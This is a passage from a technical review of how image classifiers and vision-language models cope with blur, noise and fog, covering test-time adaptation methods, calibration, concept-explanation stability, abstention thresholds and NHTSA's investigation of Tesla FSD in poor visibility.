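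The method makes each pass through the training set take about 2.7 times as long. It also combines poorly with some other techniques. For example, using it with AugMix's consistency penalty lowered accuracy on TinyImageNet-C. Siedel and colleagues tested it only on small images, so its value for full-size ImageNet photographs is unknown.

### Cleaning the picture first

Restoration removes the noise or blur before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. In Borkar and Karam's tests, a standard denoising program almost matched their repair units, but a deblurring program did not help AlexNet. Vasiljevic and colleagues supplied a deblurring program with the exact blur, which raised VGG-16's top-five accuracy under the strongest defocus from 61.6 to 87.0 per cent. Fine-tuning on several strengths of defocus reached 87.2 per cent on the same pictures without this information. Deblurring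 took about four minutes per picture on a graphics processor, and a real photograph would first require an estimate of its blur.

A restored picture can be closer to the original than another restoration and still be harder to recognise. Suppose blur has turned fine stripes into a uniform grey, and the original row of pixels was either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 0, 1, 0, with equal probability. A program that picks one pattern is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 1 at every pixel, so its average squared error is 0.5. A program that leaves every pixel at 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. Training for the smallest error therefore favours the grey row, but a filter that detects stripes would respond to either striped pattern and not to the grey.

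Small leftover errors can also grow inside the classifier, as Liao and colleagues found when they cleaned attacked images pixel by pixel.

#### Recovering features instead of pixels

A program can also try to repair the features a network has computed from a degraded image. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Feature Fidelity* with models that answer questions about images. DINOv3, a vision transformer, computed the features, and a recovery module shifted them towards their values for the clean image. A small network called the readout then translated them into a form that a language model could use.

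They compared four combinations, with and without recovery and with a readout either trained only on clean features or adapted to its new inputs. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's score on the GQA question set, averaged over clean pictures and two levels of degradation.

| Features | Readout trained on clean features (%) | Adapted readout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As calculated | 58.99 | 59.74 |
| Recovered | 58.82 | 59.67 |

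Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four models and nine sets of questions, for a total of 36 cases. With the original readout, recovery raised the score in only 6 cases. Adapting the readout to recovered features raised the score in 33. With the adapted readout, recovery beat the unrepaired features in only 10 cases.

These results have two limitations. In the example above, adapting the readout gained 0.85 points, but further training on recovered clean pictures alone accounted for 0.53 of them, so not all of the benefit came from practice with degradation. The recovery module also failed to bring the features closer to their clean values when checked on GQA pictures. A second module, trained on a general collection of photographs, did bring features closer on ImageNet. With the original readout, it raised two scores slightly and lowered five, while adapting the readout again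 raised all seven. This second test supports the main conclusion better, although Zhu and colleagues measured closeness and question answering on different pictures.

### Re-estimating a channel's mean and spread

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, a step that keeps the activations of each channel in a standard range. It usually stands between a filter's weighted sum z and ReLU:

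z′ = γ (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and training sets the scale γ and the shift β. After training, μ and σ normally stay fixed at their values for the training images.

Suppose a channel's sums on clean pictures are 1, 1, 3 and 3, where 3 means its feature is present. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. With γ = 1 and β = 0, normalisation gives −1, −1, 1 and 1, and ReLU turns these into 0, 0, 1 and 1. Now suppose fog halves every sum and adds 2, which gives 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5. With the old mean and standard deviation, the activations become 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so two of them are positive where the feature is absent. The foggy sums have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Normalising with these values restores the activations to 0, 0, 1 and 1.

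Re-estimating the mean and standard deviation works here because fog changed all the sums in the same way. If noise had instead turned 1, 1, 3, 3 into 1, 3, 1, 3, both statistics would be unchanged, so re-estimating them would not help.

Results for individual degradations fit this reasoning. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, list the errors of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity:

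| Degradation | Error with training values (%) | Error with re-estimated values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 46.7 | 12.6 |
| Defocus blur | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| Fog | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 72.3 | 28.1 |
| Impulse noise | 72.9 | 36.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 54.3 | 35.3 |
| JPEG compression | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Re-estimating batch normalization statistics works very well for low-contrast images, while training on noise can make networks perform worse on them. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), like Schneider and colleagues, found that re-estimation improves robustness considerably.

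#### How many pictures it takes

A few pictures give only a rough estimate of the mean and variance. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix the new values, μₜ, with those from training, μₛ:

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

The variance follows the same rule. n is the number of new pictures, and N sets how much weight the training values keep. With N = 16 and n = 8, the training values get two thirds of the weight. The next table gives the mCE when the network adapts to 8 pictures at a time or to thousands, all with the same type and severity of degradation.

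| Network | No adaptation | 8 pictures | Thousands of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram images first | 51.7 | – | 51.6 |
| Much wider ResNeXt-101, Instagram images first | 45.7 | – | 47.3 |

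The accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent without any change to its weights, recovering nearly a third of the accuracy lost to degradation. Using even one image lowered the mCE to 71.4. The gain is smaller for networks that are already robust and disappears after training on Instagram images, perhaps because those images had already exposed the network to similar shifts.

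Fixed normalisation values may contribute to a network's sensitivity to degradation. Two versions of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation had an mCE of about 72, better than the ordinary version but much worse than the adapted one.

### Training on the network's own predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go one step further. Their method re-estimates the mean and standard deviation, then also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1 per cent of the network's parameters. Since the new pictures have no labels, it lowers the entropy of the network's own predictions:

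H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. On degraded pictures, confident predictions are more often correct, so making the network more confident can move it in a useful direction. The method takes one small step after each batch and applies the result to the next.

The method, called TENT, had an average error of 44.0 per cent on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, compared with 49.9 per cent for re-estimation alone and 51.7 per cent for training with AugMix. TENT had a lower error than a network trained on specially chosen noise for every type of degradation except noise.

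Lower entropy does not guarantee a better label. In the invented example of the noisy Persian cat, the network gave probabilities of 41 per cent for the cat, 49 for the chow-chow and 10 for the toy poodle. A small step that lowers this entropy raises the chow-chow's logit several times as much as the cat's, which makes the network more confident in the wrong label. TENT relies on the other pictures in the batch to counter such errors, because all of them share the same γ and β. This fails when too many predictions are wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits mislabelled 71.3 per cent of photographed house numbers before adaptation and 79.8 per cent afterwards.

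### When adaptation goes wrong

Re-estimation works poorly on very small batches because the averages mostly reflect the particular pictures in them rather than the degradation. Without using the training values to steady the estimate, Schneider and colleagues needed about 8 pictures per batch to do better than no adaptation, and 16 to 32 to get most of the gain. Maharana and colleagues recommend at least 64 for methods of this kind.

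Batches that mix clean and degraded pictures cause a different error. If the clean and foggy pictures from the earlier example are normalised together, the shared mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation about 0.94, so the clean feature's activation falls from 1 to 0.53. A batch that shows only one kind of object is also a problem, because the object's features raise the channel means and normalisation subtracts part of them as if they were fog.

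TENT can also deteriorate over time, since each step builds on earlier mistakes. Maharana and colleagues, in their comparison, tested the networks on 15 degradations of CIFAR-10 pictures in a fixed order, without resetting them. On Gaussian noise, which came first, TENT had an error of 24.8 per cent, compared with 28.1 per cent for re-estimation alone. On low contrast, which came later, TENT's error was 20.3 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for re-estimation. After ten rounds of the sequence, TENT's error can exceed 50 per cent, more than the 43.5 per cent of a network that never adapted. The network also becomes overconfident. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, found that the mismatch between confidence and accuracy tripled while TENT adapted to Gaussian noise.

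Newer methods are designed to prevent this drift. CoTTA keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are a slow average of the adapting network's weights, and trains the adapting network to match the copy's predictions. It also resets randomly chosen weights to their original values. RMT uses a similar pair of networks with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong predictions. EcoTTA saves memory by freezing the original network and training small added modules. The table gives errors at the highest severity, on a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C.

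| Method | CIFAR-10-C (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 82.0 |
| Re-estimation alone | 20.4 | 65.2 |
| TENT | 20.7 | 62.5 |
| EcoTTA | 16.8 | 57.5 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 56.2 |
| RMT | 13.9 | 54.8 |

RMT gives the best result in both columns, but it roughly doubles the memory needed and still mislabels more than half of the ImageNet pictures. Its score also benefits from test conditions that a camera in use would not reliably have. Batches on CIFAR-10-C contain 200 pictures, the order of the degradations is fixed, and every picture belongs to a known class. A camera in use might also receive pictures designed to push the adaptation in a harmful direction.

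Networks without batch normalisation need other methods. On street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, a transformer that labels every pixel performed slightly worse with either re-estimation or TENT than with no adaptation.

### Choosing a remedy

Augmentation and re-estimation work well together, and both are practical for an ordinary convolutional network. Restoration and fine-tuning on a particular degradation make more sense when that degradation is known, as with a scanner or a fixed industrial camera.

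| Remedy | What it needs beforehand | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on degraded images | The likely types of degradation | A few more passes through the training images | Types unlike those in training, such as straight motion blur after training on defocus |
| Stability training | Suitable small distortions | An extra copy of each training image | Distortions very different from those in training |
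| AugMix | No knowledge of the degradation | Three versions of each training image | Much of the error under frosted-glass blur and elastic distortion |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | An image-to-image network to distort | Generating altered pictures, plus the cost of AugMix | About half of the errors under frosted-glass blur, snow and zoom blur |
| Repainted synthetic pictures | An image generator and a collection of paintings | About 2.7 times the training time | About half of the pictures in TinyImageNet-C |
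| Larger networks and web-scale data | No knowledge of the degradation | Far more computation and data | Distortions that are rare on the web |
| Restoring the picture | The type of degradation, and often its strength | Up to minutes per picture for deblurring | Detail that the degradation has erased |
| Re-estimating normalisation values | Several pictures with the same degradation | Very little computation | Impulse noise, frosted-glass blur and compression, and networks without batch normalisation |
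| TENT and its successors | A steady supply of similar pictures | An update per batch, and up to twice the memory | Severe noise, mixed batches and, for TENT, long use without a reset |

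## Confidence, explanations and safe use on poor images

Even after augmentation or adaptation, networks mislabel many degraded pictures, so a system's safety also depends on whether it assigns low confidence to its errors, whether any explanation it gives still fits the picture, and whether it detects inputs too poor to use. Most of the evidence on these points comes from pictures with ordinary degradations, and some comes from clean pictures.

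### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is normally the softmax probability of the label it chooses. The classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, ECE, is the average difference:

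ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, calculated the ECE of two compact models that answer questions about images. They are SmolVLM2, with 500 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits each to save memory. Both models write answers as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and Erol used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence in each answer. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The table shows SmolVLM2's answers to 2,000 questions about clean images.

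| Confidence range (%) | Answers | Average confidence (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 1 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| 30–40 | 23 | 37.3 | 39.1 |
| 40–50 | 148 | 45.9 | 46.0 |
| 50–60 | 305 | 55.4 | 42.3 |
| 60–70 | 448 | 65.5 | 45.3 |
| 70–80 | 529 | 75.1 | 45.8 |
| 80–90 | 402 | 84.3 | 49.8 |
| 90–100 | 144 | 93.3 | 72.2 |

The bin from 80 to 90 per cent adds 402/2,000 × (84.3 − 49.8) = 6.9 percentage points to the error, and all the bins together give an ECE of 22.8 points. Accuracy hardly changes between confidences of 40 and 90 per cent, so a more confident answer in this range is barely more likely to be right.

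Qwen2.5-VL did worse. It gave all 2,000 answers a confidence of about 99.9 per cent, so its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Only 55.6 per cent of the answers were correct, so its ECE was 44.3 points. Erol notes that very short answers may push the confidence measure towards 100 per cent.

When the models wrote captions instead, SmolVLM2 was underconfident. Most of its captions had a confidence between 37 and 63 per cent, and 92.2 per cent counted as correct. The scoring was lenient, because a caption needed to share only one content word with the reference caption.

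### How degradation changes confidence

Blur often makes a network less confident. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured this with the entropy of VGG-16's predictions. They also reported the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over all pictures, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class.

| Test images | Entropy | Cross-entropy | Entropy after fine-tuning on blur |
|---|---|---|---|
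| Sharp | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 2.61 | 2.65 | 1.36 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 3.80 | 3.87 | 1.66 |

An entropy of 1.18 corresponds to about 3 equally likely classes, and 3.80 to about 45. Vasiljevic and colleagues consider this encouraging, because a program could ask the user for another picture when confidence is low.

Lower confidence on degraded images does not guarantee good calibration, because accuracy may fall faster than confidence. Suppose a network is 90 per cent accurate on clean images, with an average confidence of 92 per cent, and 40 per cent accurate on blurred ones, with an average confidence of 65 per cent. Its overconfidence has grown from 2 to 25 percentage points.

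In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration tended to get worse as the degradation became more severe, and that good calibration on clean pictures did not reliably carry over to degraded ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best. Adapting a network to degraded pictures can also harm calibration, as Nam and colleagues found with the adaptation method TENT.

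VGG-16 seems to have been an exception under defocus. A perfectly calibrated network's average entropy equals its average cross-entropy, because its probabilities match how often each class is correct. VGG-16's two averages differed by only 0.02 on sharp pictures and 0.06 under the strongest defocus. This doesn't prove good calibration, since overconfidence on some pictures can offset underconfidence on others. Vasiljevic and colleagues also averaged the predictions over many crops of each picture, which may have made the predictions less extreme.

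Erol's much smaller blur test used 100 questions that both compact models had answered correctly, and blurred the pictures with a nominal standard deviation of 2 pixels. The effective value was only about 1.3 pixels because the 5 × 5 window cuts off the edges of the bell curve. Both models then answered 97 questions correctly, but with so few questions the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 7 percentage points.

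An uncompressed version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 97 both before and after the blur. The compressed version fell from 100 to 97, which Erol takes as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive. But it started at 100 only because Erol had selected questions that it answered correctly, so its score could only stay the same or fall. Erol measured confidence only on clean pictures, so it is unknown whether Qwen2.5-VL's confidence stays at 99.9 per cent when a picture is blurred.

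### Explanations that change before the label

A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for a list of concepts and then calculates the label from those scores alone. For a bird, the concepts might include a yellow crest or white feathers. This design is meant to let a person check which concepts led to the label.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these explanations survive image degradation. All three models it tests process the image with the same CLIP vision transformer. Two, Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM, score 4,589 named concepts. The third, DCBM, scores 2,048 visual concepts, each represented by a small crop from a training image.

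The test used ten types of degradation at five severities. Motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog came from ImageNet-C, and the other six imitate problems such as dead pixels, missing lines and objects that block the view. For each picture, Zhang and colleagues compared the leading concept before and after degradation. The leading concept is the one whose score is highest relative to its usual level. The table gives DCBM's results on ImageNet, averaged over the ten types.

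| Severity | Pictures whose leading concept changed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 70 |
| 1 | 58 | 60 |
| 2 | 68 | 53 |
| 3 | 77 | 45 |
| 4 | 85 | 36 |
| 5 | 91 | 27 |

At severity 1, accuracy fell by only 10 percentage points, to 60 per cent, but the leading concept stayed the same in only 42 per cent of the pictures. At least 18 per cent of the pictures therefore had a correct label but a different leading concept.

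Label-free CBM was slightly more stable. Its leading concept changed in 55 per cent of the images at severity 1, 70 per cent at severity 3 and 83 per cent at severity 5. Its accuracy fell from 75 per cent on clean images to 67, 53 and 35 per cent at the same severities. For DCBM on CIFAR-10, the lightest fog changed the leading concept in 43 per cent of the images but did not lower accuracy.

The ranking of concepts can change easily because many have nearly equal scores. In one photograph of a cockatoo, dead pixels lowered the leading concept's activation in DCBM from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The standard deviation of this activation across images is only 0.00003, so it fell from 4.4 to 1.6 standard deviations above its average, and the predicted label changed to "American egret". Motion blur also reordered the concepts for this photograph but left the label correct.

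#### Whether the new concepts are false

These results are the closest recent evidence that degraded pictures activate the wrong features, but they do not measure spurious activations directly. A concept can move to first place without any increase in its own score if the previous top concept's score falls. The new top concept may also describe something that is in the picture. However, the changes went beyond first place, and at severity 5 fewer than two of the original top five concepts remained on average. The results do not establish whether named concepts would change as often in a convolutional network, because CLIP's transformer processed all the images.

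The concept layer makes the explanations unstable, but it is probably not the main reason for the lost accuracy. At severity 3, a linear classifier trained on the same CLIP outputs without any concepts lost 23.0 percentage points of accuracy, while the three concept models lost between 22.3 and 24.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the damage appears mainly in the concept scores, because the direction of CLIP's output is largely preserved. However, the cosine similarity between the clean and degraded outputs averaged 0.72 at severity 5, which corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees, a sizeable change.

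Removing the least stable concepts helps a little. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each concept's score changed on average, removed the 22 to 41 per cent that changed most and retrained the final layer. Accuracy on ImageNet images at severity 3 rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it. On bird photographs, the gains ranged from 1.8 to 9.5 points. DCBM's stable concepts were mostly large, sharp crops of whole objects, and its unstable ones were small, thin and low-resolution.

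### Rejecting poor pictures

One safeguard is to check image quality before relying on the label. In *Towards Robust Classification with Image Quality Assessment*, Feng and Cai (2020) trained a small additional network to use the classifier's output and an automatic quality score to flag images the classifier would probably mislabel. They report that it effectively identified both poor-quality and adversarial images when used with a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

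The quality score alone would be a weak check. ResNet-152 performed fairly well when overall brightness shifted, even when the picture looked poor, but could make serious errors when colour saturation changed. Adversarial pictures had an average score of 0.38, only slightly below the 0.45 for clean ones. Scores for clean pictures varied by more than this difference, so any threshold would either miss many attacks or reject many good pictures.

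Checks inside the network can fail too. Even at severity 5, DCBM's concept activations had almost the same overall size and entropy as on clean pictures, because its softmax step makes them add up to 1. A monitor that tracked only size and entropy would have missed the change. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the order of the concepts instead, but in practice a monitor would have no clean copy of the picture to compare against.

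#### Refusing to answer

A system can also abstain, which means giving no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. This raises accuracy on the remaining questions only if confidence helps to separate right from wrong. SmolVLM2's answers to the 2,000 questions about clean pictures show the cost:

| Minimum confidence (%) | Questions answered (%) | Answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 47.8 |
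| 80 | 27 | 55.7 |
| 90 | 7 | 72.2 |

A confidence threshold of 80 per cent would discard almost three quarters of the answers and still leave many errors. It would be useless for the same model's captions, because only one of the 2,000 exceeded it and that one was wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL, every answer would pass the threshold. A threshold therefore needs testing on the task it will be used for and, if the system will be used on degraded pictures, at each severity.

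Asking a model to check its own answer is not a safe substitute. Erol took answers that SmolVLM2 and Qwen2.5-VL had both got right and asked the models whether it was true that the object was *not* shown. SmolVLM2 failed all 100 checks on captions and 98 of 100 on questions. Qwen2.5-VL failed 14 of the caption checks and 51 of the question checks. The images were clean, and the difficult wording may account for some of the failures. Still, a similar error about an obstacle on a road could be dangerous.

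#### Second sensors and warnings

A second sensor can help if it fails under different conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera system misses 1 in 50 vehicles in fog and a radar system misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent, both systems miss only 1 in 5,000 vehicles. The benefit is smaller if the same situations cause both to fail. False alarms can also increase, because either sensor may report an obstacle that isn't there. The system therefore needs a rule for deciding which sensor to trust when they disagree.

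The system must detect a poor image early enough for a person to respond to the warning. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 28 metres every second, so a correct warning can still come too late. A more sensitive detector would warn earlier but also give more false alarms, which drivers may learn to ignore.

### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's driver-assistance software. It relies entirely on cameras, and the driver must supervise it. Tesla began moving away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021 and introduced a system to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

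The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and described the suspected problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

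The 3.2 million figure is the number of vehicles under investigation, not the number that have failed. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes the count may be missing some crashes, because Tesla said limits in its data prevented it from identifying all of them consistently.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. In other crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, and concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

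NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and set a deadline of 12 August. The investigation was still open, and NHTSA described the defect as alleged. The agency asked which conditions the software cannot recognise, and how much time passes from the first obstruction of the view to its detection, and from detection to the warning. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another request concerned a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

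The case involves several possible failures that need separate evidence:

| Possible failure | What happens | Evidence published by NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Lost visibility | Glare, fog or dust hides part of the road from the cameras | Reduced visibility in the crashes under investigation |
| Undetected degradation | The software does not recognise the poor view or warns too late | The main concern, based on the crashes reviewed |
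| False activation | A network responds to something that is not there | No finding |

The missed vehicles suggest absent or weakened responses rather than false ones. NHTSA asked Tesla which updates had reduced false detections, and the unnecessary braking they cause, in poor visibility, but the question does not establish that such detections caused any of the nine crashes. Even a confirmed case of false braking would show only that the whole system had reacted to something that was not there. To attribute the braking to false activations, investigators would need recordings from inside the networks, like those Cao and colleagues used to trace the panda's change of label.
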